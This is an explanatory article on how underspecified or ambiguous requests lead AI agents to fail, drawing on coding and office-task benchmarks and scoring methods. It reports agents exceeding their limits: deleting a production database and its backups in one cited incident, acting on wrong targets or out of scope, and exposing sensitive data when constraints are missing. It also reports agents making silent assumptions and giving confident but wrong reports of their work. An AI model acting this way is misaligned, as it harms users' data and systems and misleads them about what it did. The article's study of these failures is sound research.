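# Ambiguous and underspecified task requests as predictors of AI agent failure

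## What an underspecified request is

An underspecified request lacks information that even an expert would need to be sure of producing the intended result. People have always given each other such requests, but they matter more now that people hand whole tasks to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program for typed commands), a web browser or a code editor. A colleague who gets an unclear instruction can come back and ask, but an agent may settle on one reading, work on it for an hour and return something polished, and the user may not notice that the agent made a choice.

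Someone who has sent out the sales numbers every month could probably handle the request "Pull together last month's sales numbers and send them to the team" without asking any questions. A newcomer, however skilled, would have to ask, and an agent is often in the same position.

The request is everything the agent receives about the task before it starts, including the typed message, any standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools. The harness is the software between the message and the model, and it manages the model's context (the text in front of it), its tools and its loop of actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and harness together. The same message can therefore reach the same model with quite different instructions, context and tools, depending on the product.

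Acceptance criteria are stated conditions that let someone other than the author tell whether the task is done. For the sales request, they might require a row for every region and a total that matches the ledger. A constraint is a limit on how the task may be done. It can be a forbidden action, a permission, or something to preserve. "Email nobody outside the company" and "leave the original spreadsheet unchanged" are both constraints. The sales request contains neither acceptance criteria nor constraints, which is typical of how people write to someone they trust.

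### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

A gap is one missing, ambiguous or contradictory piece of information in a request. A phrase is ambiguous only if it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different results. The sales request leaves out which file or system holds the numbers, and at least two of its terms are ambiguous. "The team" could be the sales team or the whole department. "Sales" could mean orders placed or payments received, and the two totals will differ.

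*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that varies what agents know about a task, illustrates the difference between missing and ambiguous information with a very small task. The full request asks the agent to count the lines in a text file and submit the count as a single integer. The ambiguous version asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, so either a line count or a paragraph of prose would do. The version with missing information gives the file's location and some access rules but doesn't specify what to produce.

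A single verb can make a request ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents know when not to act, includes instructions to "finalize" something, which can mean saving it or sending it. A user who means one has little reason to notice the other meaning, and sending a message is much harder to undo than saving it.

Contradictory information is a separate problem. Suppose the sales request also said that the figures must stay within the finance department, but half the team works elsewhere. Each instruction is clear, but no result satisfies both. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from well-specified tasks in a controlled way, excludes conflicting context. Huang and colleagues also test no condition built around a contradiction, so neither benchmark measures how contradictions affect agents' performance.

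Researchers do not agree on the terms. Pu and colleagues reserve "underspecification" for missing information and use "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings. They separate the two because an ambiguous question has several potentially complete answers, whereas a request missing a critical detail has no solution until someone supplies it. The distinction is not always clear. "Use the March file" is clear in a folder with one March file. If the folder has two, the request is ambiguous, but one could equally say that it lacks a version number. Huang and colleagues use "underspecification" for both, and this wider sense is more practical for a person judging a request, because in either case the agent has to look, ask or guess.

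### The expert test

Every request leaves something out, so the definition needs a threshold. The most usable one comes from OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for software developers who screened coding tasks for a benchmark. The annotator imagines an experienced engineer who has the task description and full access to the code but cannot ask for clarification, then judges whether the description is good enough for "a meaningful attempt at a solution". *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rubric to define a request as underspecified if it lacks information an expert would need to create a successful solution.

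Imagining an expert in the agent's place rules out lack of skill as the cause of failure. If a competent person would fail because a fact is missing, a more capable model can only do better by guessing better. The expert also has the same access as the agent, so the test covers the request together with its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) emphasizes that a query that is underspecified in one context may be well specified in another, and that the number of linguistic readings doesn't decide which it is. For example, "Fix the failing test" is a complete request if exactly one test fails.

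The same paper, though, requires the available information to determine the intended sequence of actions uniquely, which is too strict if read literally. Two engineers may open different files, write different code and both deliver what the user wanted. A request has to specify the result and the limits, but not every step in between.

A short request is not necessarily underspecified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a bug report for the mathematics library sympy as an example of a clear request, though the report contains only a title and a few lines of code that trigger an error. An engineer can run the code to see the error, and knows the job is done when the code runs without it.

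The expert test is weak because somebody has to imagine the expert, and the person who wrote the request is badly placed to do so because they already know the answer. Anthropic's companion test for the acceptance criteria is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on whether the work passes. A request can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, any competent analyst could produce a sales summary, but two managers could still disagree about whether it was the right one.

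### Why people leave things out

Linguists regard omission as a normal feature of language. *Position* (2026), a paper on the division of labour between natural and formal languages, traces the idea to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how speakers convey more than they literally say, and to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who stressed that listeners draw inferences from "common ground", the knowledge both parties take as shared. The paper also links underspecification to the autonomy speakers give listeners, which seems right for much everyday delegation. Someone who asks for "a chart" without naming the colours usually either doesn't care about them or trusts the other person's taste.

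Shared history makes requests even shorter. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments in which people described unfamiliar patterns to each other over the telephone, and other studies in which pairs communicated more efficiently over time by developing shorthand for the things they worked with. Between such partners, a terse request is a sign that communication works, but the same shorthand causes difficulty when one of them sends it to an agent that wasn't there when it developed.

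Users could not specify everything even if they tried. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that nobody can realistically anticipate every detail an assistant will need. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents under realistic requests, explicitly does not advise people to write benchmark-style reports for every piece of software work. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that simply adding all the requirements does not consistently help, because models have a limited ability to follow instructions and because requirements can conflict.

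An agent can also fill many gaps without help. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separate informational details, such as what the program should do, from navigational ones, such as which files need changing, which an agent can find by searching the code. Pu and colleagues draw a similar line between the name of an input file, which an agent could find by listing a folder, and the specific name of an output file, which somebody has to state. In one of their payroll tasks, a borderline case, they delete the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The request still names an attendance file and a list of salary rates and asks for a table with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so a payroll clerk would probably calculate the earnings without noticing that the instruction was missing.

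Under OpenAI's rubric, a task description with "some blanks to fill in" but one sensible interpretation is only mildly deficient. A description is much worse if nobody can tell what a successful solution would look like. Trial runs are one way for someone about to delegate work to find out which gaps matter. Outcome-critical gaps make agents fail in every trial unless someone fills them. Benign gaps are those that agents reliably fill correctly from the surroundings.

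### What a request has to convey

Five kinds of information cover most of what an expert would look for. The sales request shows what each can amount to in practice.

- Goal: what should exist when the work is over. A table, a chart or a written commentary? For which products, and in how much detail?
- Acceptance criteria: how someone else could tell that it is finished and correct. Which total must it agree with?
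- Inputs: the files, systems and versions to work from. Last month's numbers may sit in a sales database and also in a spreadsheet that somebody corrected by hand.
- Context: the background needed to read the request correctly. Who is "the team", and does this company count a sale at the order or at the payment?
- Constraints: what the agent may not do, or may do only with approval. May it open individual customer records? May it send the email, or only draft it?

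This division is a convenience, and some facts don't fit neatly under one item. It helps mainly because researchers categorize the same information differently and sometimes use one word for different things. Pu and colleagues sort information into four dimensions, which they derived from how agents failed on 33 office tasks. Huang and colleagues use three dimensions and make each either ambiguous or missing, which gives six deficient versions of every task in addition to the full one.

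| A request must convey | LHAW: four dimensions | AM-Bench: three domains, each ambiguous or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal (target, format, content); also most of Constraint (thresholds, date ranges, selection rules, rounding) | Goal (final state, deliverables) |
| Acceptance criteria | Goal (acceptance) | Goal (completion requirements) |
| Inputs | Input (source, location, identifier, version) | Context (entities, inputs) |
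| Context | Context (terminology, business rules, conventions, knowledge of tools) | Context (environment, operational information) |
| Constraints | Constraint (method) | Constraint (permitted actions, access and approval rules, things to preserve) |

LHAW and AM-Bench use the word "constraint" differently. In LHAW it mostly covers parameters of the result, such as "top 5", "last 12 months" or "2 decimal places", and an agent that lacks them produces the wrong list. In AM-Bench it covers what the agent may touch, so an agent that lacks this information may produce the right list but open files it should have left alone. A spending cap such as "under $500" could fit either meaning. Averaging the two benchmarks' figures for "constraint gaps" would therefore combine different kinds of failure. "Context" is nearly as ambiguous, because AM-Bench counts the inputs as part of it.

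### How a coding benchmark measures success

Much of the evidence on underspecified requests comes from programming, where a computer can check the result. The tests used are modeled on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where developers keep and discuss code. A GitHub project has a repository (all its files), issues (bug reports or feature requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

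For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The issue text averages 195 words, and the repository averages about 438,000 lines of code. The agent must edit the code to resolve the issue. Of the five items above, the issue has to convey the goal, and the repository supplies the main input and much of the context.

The acceptance criteria are in tests that the agent cannot see. Some fail on the old code and must pass after the edit, to show that the agent fixed the problem. Others pass on the old code and must still pass, to show that the agent broke nothing else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the agent resolves.

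This design makes such benchmarks useful for studying gaps, but it can also make their results misleading. The new tests come from the pull request that contained the original fix, so they can require something that the issue never mentions. Anthropic gives a simple example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, in which the task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests looked for it in one particular place. An agent that saves the script elsewhere fails because it guessed wrong. It also can't ask, because in the standard set-up, as *RealSWE* describes it, the agent receives the task once and works without further interaction.

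Tests of this kind examine the edited code but not the steps the agent took to produce it, so they can miss entirely that the agent broke a constraint. Huang and colleagues therefore score each run twice, once on whether the agent completed the task and once, from a log of its actions, on whether it kept to the limits. A run counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

Agents are also inconsistent from one run to the next, so researchers often let them try a task several times. The measure pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three tries. More generally, if an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *s* of them succeed, the estimate for *k* tries is

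pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all failures. With three attempts and *k* = 3, the formula gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The stricter counterpart, pass^3, counts only tasks that the agent solves all three times.

Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each of three independent tries has a pass^3 of about 42%. By the same arithmetic, its pass@3 is about 98%. Huang and colleagues describe two agents that both succeed in a third of their runs but have different pass@3 scores. The first solves every task once in three tries, so its pass@3 is 100%. The second solves a third of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, so its pass@3 is 33%.

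Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, so an agent can pass an underspecified task with one lucky guess. A person who delegates a task usually runs it once. Missing information that barely lowers pass@3 may still cause two out of three runs to fail.

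## How an agent comes to solve the wrong problem

Suppose a user asks an agent for last month's sales numbers. The agent opens the sales database and finds a table of orders with dates and amounts. The table looks like what the user wants, so the agent adds up the orders by region, draws a chart and writes a paragraph about which region grew fastest. It confirms that the regional figures add up to the total and that the total matches the orders table. It then emails the team and reports that the figures agree with the database.

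The agent's total is wrong because the finance manager counts a sale when the money arrives, and the agent did not. The agent did the arithmetic correctly and actually ran its checks, but it made its mistake at the first table it used, and every later step depended on that table.

A gap like this may not be visible when the work starts. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which agents come across gaps as they work. One database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". When the researchers took away the tools for exploring the database, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about far fewer of the gaps. An agent therefore often finds the gap partway through the job, when it already has a plausible default.

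Running the task again doesn't necessarily reveal the guess, because the agent may make the same one each time. Pu and colleagues set aside a class of altered requests that they call "new tasks", where every trial fails but all trials reach the same result. For example, deleting the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a sensible request to find all users. Of 233 altered office tasks, 18 fell into this class.

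Later work can also inherit the error. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. After a mistake that nobody flagged, the next request failed about twice as often. This was partly because the requests after a mistake were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' own code. The researchers had models audit the requests for missing information, so most of these mistakes probably had other causes, but misreading a request would also leave faulty code for later requests to build on.

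### Why the agent's own tests miss the error

A test checks work against somebody's idea of what it should do. When the agent writes both the work and the test, they come from the same reading of the request. In the sales example, the agent checked a sum of orders against a table of orders, which could never show that the manager wanted payments.

Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly:

odds of the right reading after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right reading) / P(pass | wrong reading)

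A competent agent can implement a wrong reading of a request about as well as a right one, and its own test will pass about as often either way. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the agent read the request correctly. The test is still worth running because it can catch crashes and slips in the code.

Studies of coding agents show this pattern. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests and code together and revises them until they agree. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages, compares runs on the same task and stage. Runs that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for runs that ended with a failing one.

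An agent's code is more likely to be correct when the agent has checked it against something it didn't write. In an analysis of 893 runs, *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that the finished code passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when the agent had run the project's test file or module where those tests belong, compared with 60% when it had run only a script of its own.

None of these results separates misreadings from ordinary bugs. The closest evidence comes from *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), which had agents write tests from written requirements and measured whether the tests caught faults planted in the software. Among tests that missed faults, 90–99% fell short where the requirement left the setup ambiguous or did not state the expected outcome. In one group of 25 scenarios, the requirement named a few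 fields of a response, but the reference test compared the whole response. Only 9 of the agents' 320 passing tests in that group caught every fault. In 120 of 200 cases that the researchers examined, the missing information was somewhere in the agent's own workspace.

Asking another agent to review the work doesn't solve the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code, half of it wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct code. A reviewer with the same incomplete request may well also fill the gap with the same guess. Outside feedback helped more. When the researchers told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

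### Silent assumptions, generic questions and invented constraints

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, a benchmark of how coding models deal with unclear instructions, describe three ways of mishandling a gap:

- Silent assumption: the model picks a likely reading and writes the code, for example by taking "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values.
- Generic question: the model notices a problem but asks something like "Can you provide more details?", which doesn't tell the user what is missing.
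- Invented constraint: the model makes up a condition, such as "I will assume the data is sorted", and carries on.

The paper calls silent assumption the most common failure when a model can reply only once, but it gives no counts for any of the three failures. The sales agent made a silent assumption. An invented constraint can be less harmful if the model states it, because the user can then object to it.

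A generic question can also end in a guess. ClarEval's simulated user follows a script of keywords and answers. If a question matches no keyword, the user replies that it has no specific requirements and that the model should follow standard best practices. A busy human could easily give the same reply, which adds no information about the task and leaves the model free to guess.

Li and colleagues built the benchmark from 750 short programming problems. They had GPT-4o write three unclear versions of each, for a total of 2,250 requests. One version removes the goal, so that "return the sum of all even numbers" becomes "process them". Another removes a premise, such as the requirement that a palindrome be the shortest one. The third replaces an exact term with a vague one. Three senior engineers reviewed these requests, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12%.

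Eleven models and coding tools then worked on the requests. Their first replies identified 54–66% of the missing premises on average. When the conversation could continue, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of them and CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. These figures probably overstate how well the models perform, because the instructions told all eleven to ask about unclear requests rather than guess.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions. It solved 89.02% of the clear problems and 8.94% of the unclear ones. Much of this drop follows from the design, because essential information was deliberately removed from the unclear requests, and reviewers checked that each one was unsolvable without assumptions. Even a skilled programmer couldn't tell, for example, that "process them" means adding up the even numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary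 requests fail.

ClarEval's main example also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a gap. The original task is to "sort" a list by its "id" key, and the unclear version replaces "sort" with "organize". CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking, which the paper marks as a failure. GPT-5 Coder asked whether the order should be ascending or descending, which the paper marks as a success. But the original wording, as the paper gives it, doesn't specify a direction either, and ascending order is the usual default, so CodeLlama's guess may well have been correct.

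### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The gaps in ClarEval are artificial. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps that developers had left in real requests. They collected 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 software projects. They then compared each issue with its discussion and the fix that the project accepted, and reconstructed the requirements that the issue had left implicit, an average of 4.53 per task.

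One issue from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up data, describes a bug in which importing tab-separated files strips spaces from the ends of values even when the user has turned trimming off. The issue doesn't specify whether the import of comma-separated files should change too, but the reconstructed requirement is that it must not. An agent could easily change both and write a passing test for each. If the project already has a test that covers this case for comma-separated files, that test might expose the mistake.

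Zhou and colleagues ran three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, twice on every task. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge where each failed run first went wrong. Failure to recover the requirements accounted for 24.5–46.0% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model, and was the largest source of failure for most combinations.

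Those percentages are shares of all runs, including successful ones, so requirements failures make up a larger share of the failed runs. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved 39.3% of its runs and failed on requirements in 40.5%, which is two-thirds of its failures. Codex with the same model resolved 40.5% and failed on requirements in 26.4%, or about 44% of its failures.

The method probably inflates these numbers. The judge assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so a run with both a missed requirement and bad code counted as a requirement failure. Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 46 of 50 sampled cases, but they were applying the same rule. The researchers also derived the reference requirements partly from the finished fix, so the requirements reflect hindsight. And since the agents had no user to ask, the experiment can't show how many failures clarification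 would have prevented.

The agents' plans suggest why such errors go uncaught. Agents were much better at finding where to edit the code than at working out what to preserve there and how to check the result. Claude Code's runs covered 79.7% of the reference points about where to edit, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Coverage also fell for the other two agents, to 24.8% for OpenCode.

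### Acting on the wrong target

People can usually review a bad code change before it takes effect, but a deletion takes effect at once. In a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for building UnderSpecBench, which tests agents on DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software.

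UnderSpecBench has 69 basic tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which vary three things:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- Target also has four levels, from an exact name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread, has two levels. The wording places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

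The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so differences in behaviour come from the words. A program compares the system before and after each run to see what the agent changed. A run can be "wrong target", "out of scope" or both. The first means the agent acted on something the user didn't intend. The second means it did more than the task required, for example by using a command that was too broad.

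Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted broke at least one of these limits. The paper's abstract gives this range without stating that it excludes runs in which the agent asked or stopped. The range for all runs was 27.0–46.3%.

The table shows how outcomes changed between the clearest and least clear levels of each factor, or between low and high blast radius. All figures are shares of runs in which the agent acted.

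| Factor | Correct and within limits | Wrong target | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

An unclear target did by far the most damage. An agent can often work out a loosely worded action if only one object fits, but it can't tell from "the old one" which of several objects to delete. Even with an exact target, nearly a third of the runs went out of scope.

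The blast radius result is more worrying because the hint of greater danger made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. They also went out of scope more often on the two groups of tasks that involved live operations, such as traffic routing and alerts (59.8% and 77.2% of runs), than on the other seven groups (at most 37.6%).

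The exact rates may not apply to the strongest current agents. Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and they turned off the step in which a user approves each action. The contrast between the factors probably generalizes better than any single percentage.

### Why agents guess

One popular explanation is that benchmarks reward guessing. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asks. In the standard set-up, nobody is available to answer questions either. On a benchmark that awards 1 for success and 0 for failure, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Stopping to ask scores 0, so guessing has the higher average score however small *p* is.

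A penalty for wrong results would change this. If a wrong result loses *c* points, guessing scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and the agent should stop if *p* < *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, it should guess only if it is at least 50% confident, and with a penalty of 3 points only if it is at least 75% confident. *When and What to Ask* (2026) goes further in a reward scheme for training models on incomplete questions. A model loses 2 points for answering before the last turn, even if the answer is correct, but only 1 point for a wrong answer on the last turn. It gains 0.8 points for asking a question that addresses at least one missing item.

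The scoring argument is arithmetically sound, but it is a conjecture that it explains how current agents behave. The best support is indirect. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for relevant questions, and the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. This shows that rewards can change how a model handles missing information, but not which rewards shaped the behaviour of commercial models, whose training these studies didn't examine. Incentives shared across the industry also can't explain why models differ so much. When Ji and colleagues ran models in the same harness, Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

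The evidence that the harness matters is more direct. On the same tasks, Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, but they didn't test this. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code also has such a tool and that agents rarely use these mechanisms at the right time, so the tool can't be enough by itself.

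Many harnesses can also let an agent work without interruption, which removes a chance to catch a wrong target. Approval prompts may do little to restore that chance. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. A user who approves almost everything may not notice that a command names the wrong database, though the figure doesn't show that the approvals were mistakes.

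Vague wording may also lead agents to solve the wrong problem, but the evidence is mixed. Pu and colleagues report that phrases such as "the file" often lead agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas omitting the detail may let them notice that it is missing. ClarEval weakly supports this. GPT-4o solved 6.71% of problems with vague terms, compared with 9.76% with a missing goal and 10.37% with missing premises. In UnderSpecBench, however, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that can see several possible targets has an obvious question to ask, while a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about.

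Both findings could be true. An agent may miss that "the file" is ambiguous when one file looks like the natural choice, but notice when two files look equally likely. Neither study tests this directly, but it fits the sales example, where the agent found a plausible table of orders before it had any reason to look for payments.

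## How much failure rises when information is removed

Researchers measure the effect of missing information by running the same task with a full request and with a reduced one, then scoring both results against the full request. The measured effect ranges from a few percentage points to complete failure. Some omissions do more harm than others, but much of the range comes from how the researchers chose what to remove and what they counted as failure.

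An early experiment shows the basic design. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had screened for clear descriptions, and ran agents in three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue.
- Hidden: the agent gets a summary by GPT-4o, which had instructions to keep specific terminology but cut the detail.
- Interaction: the agent gets the same summary and can question a simulated user. GPT-4o also plays the user, who has the full issue.

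All six models, which are now fairly old, resolved more tasks in Interaction than in Hidden, and still more in Full. Both differences were statistically significant for every model. The missing details clearly mattered, but a summary removes many at once, so the experiment can't show which ones made a difference.

### Which kinds of gap cost the most

Huang and colleagues targeted one kind of information at a time. AM-Bench has 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses three times on all seven versions of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds only if it completes the task and stays within the limits.

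| Version of the request | Completed the task | Kept to the limits | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

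When the goal was missing, 80.0% of runs stayed within the limits but didn't complete the task. Ambiguous context also reduced completion, and it raised average token use (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes) to 181,100, from 106,900 with full information. The researchers suggest that agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. In one sales report task, the agent must use only the authoritative data under the full request, but must work out the context from the "available task sources" under the ambiguous one.

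When constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with full information, but every run that finished had broken at least one constraint. In a closer analysis of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the share of runs that exposed sensitive data rose from 0.7% with full information to 95.0% without the constraints.

The finished work may look acceptable even when the agent has broken a limit. In a task to summarize access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 12 reports across two harnesses, six from the full request and six from the version with ambiguous constraints. All 12 were byte-for-byte identical, although five of the runs had broken a limit.

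The 0.0% success rate should be read with caution, though, because in at least one task the request does more than leave out a rule: it points the agent towards forbidden material. The full version of this meeting-scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private material. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice fails, and so would a careful human.

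The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test. It still forbids the agent to retrieve anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions make the restricted files sound relevant to the final submission. Even with this far milder gap in the instructions, agents kept to the limits in only 46.6% of runs across all tasks, so it is safer for users to state any limit they care about.

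In LHAW, Pu and colleagues deleted small pieces of requests that agents could usually handle. They drew tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many external tools, SWE-Bench Pro has harder coding tasks than SWE-bench, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company. From the first two, they kept only tasks that each of three reference models had solved at least once in three tries. Full successes were rare in TheAgentCompany, so there they kept 13 tasks on which agents passed at least half of the intermediate checks on average.

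A model then split each request into pieces of information, rated how much each piece mattered, and deleted one or two, producing 285 reduced requests. Agents tried each one three times, first alone and then with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives pass@3, averaged over four or five models, and the arrows show how it changed when agents could ask questions.

| | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
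|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 96% | 66% | 91% |
| All reduced requests | 44% → 73% | 30% → 37% | 73% → 79% |
| Goal information deleted | 43% → 70% | 31% → 39% | 61% → 71% |
| Constraint deleted | 33% → 72% | 43% → 48% | 75% → 77% |
| Input deleted | 40% → 76% | 30% → 31% | 84% → 91% |
| Context deleted | 83% → 87% | none tested | 81% → 92% |

The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of which missing information does the most harm. Removing constraints did the most harm in MCP-Atlas, removing goals did the most in SWE-Bench Pro, and inputs and goals tied for the most in TheAgentCompany, at about the same level. Missing goals did substantial harm in every benchmark. Missing context did relatively little, but its scores appear to rest on only about 12 requests in each benchmark. The constraint figures don't contradict the 0.0% in AM-Bench, because the two benchmarks use "constraint"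 for different things.

The number of missing pieces of information also matters. In MCP-Atlas, average pass@3 was about 51% with one piece deleted and 39% with two. When agents could ask questions, the rates were nearly equal, at 71% and 73%.

An agent's results on complete requests also poorly predict its results on incomplete ones. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most successful of the five models with full information, but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the versions with information removed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least successful model with full information, was the most successful when the goal was missing.

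### Vague wording compared with deletion

In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. In LHAW, however, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded less often when information was vague than when it was missing. Pu and colleagues took 233 reduced office requests and removed the same information in three ways. The agent's pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted the information, 27.5% when they replaced it with a generic phrase, and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague one.

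One of these requests asks the agent to format a spreadsheet with a sky-blue header, give the exact colour code, and centre the cell values horizontally. The generic version asks for "an appropriate color" and the vague version for "a specific shade of blue". Deleting details left the instruction "make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough that an attentive reader would suspect something was missing, while "centered" in the vague version reads as a complete instruction.

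The two results can both be right because the benchmarks compare different things. AM-Bench's ambiguous requests often contain information that the missing versions lack. For example, the ambiguous version of the sales report task still names the tool for submitting the result and the files that it creates. In LHAW, the vague phrase replaces the same fact that deletion would remove, so it adds little information and may hide the gap. However, the LHAW comparison used only one model, and the difference of ten percentage points might not hold for others.

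### How much an answer recovers

Agents in AM-Bench could ask questions, but nobody replied. To estimate what replies would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task:

estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question during the run and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the share of matching full-information runs that succeeded.

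| Version of the request | Runs that asked | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers to the agents' questions would have helped most when the goal was missing, because agents asked most often then. They would have hardly helped when constraints were missing. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has no obvious reason to ask about it and can usually proceed without it.

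These estimates are generous to the agents that asked, because they assume that one answer restores everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had received the full request from the start. They also don't count any limits the agent broke before it asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of reduced runs in NullClaw but in only 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses, so a different set of harnesses could easily have produced larger or smaller gains.

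In LHAW, agents could get answers from a simulated user that had the original request and the deleted pieces. It answered questions about those pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement. With access to this user, Claude Opus 4.5's score on MCP-Atlas rose from 47% to 78%, still well short of its 100% on full requests. Recovery was much weaker on TheAgentCompany, where the average score rose by only seven points.

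GPT-5.2 seemed to recover completely on SWE-Bench Pro, rising from 69% to 91%, which is above its 88% on the full requests. Part of this gain may come from how the requests were labelled. Pu and colleagues labelled them using trial runs, and GPT-5.2's score without a user was exactly 0% on those labelled as always failing and 100% on the rest, which suggests that its own runs determined the labels. If GPT-5.2 failed all three runs on some requests through bad luck, it would have done better on a second attempt even without any answers.

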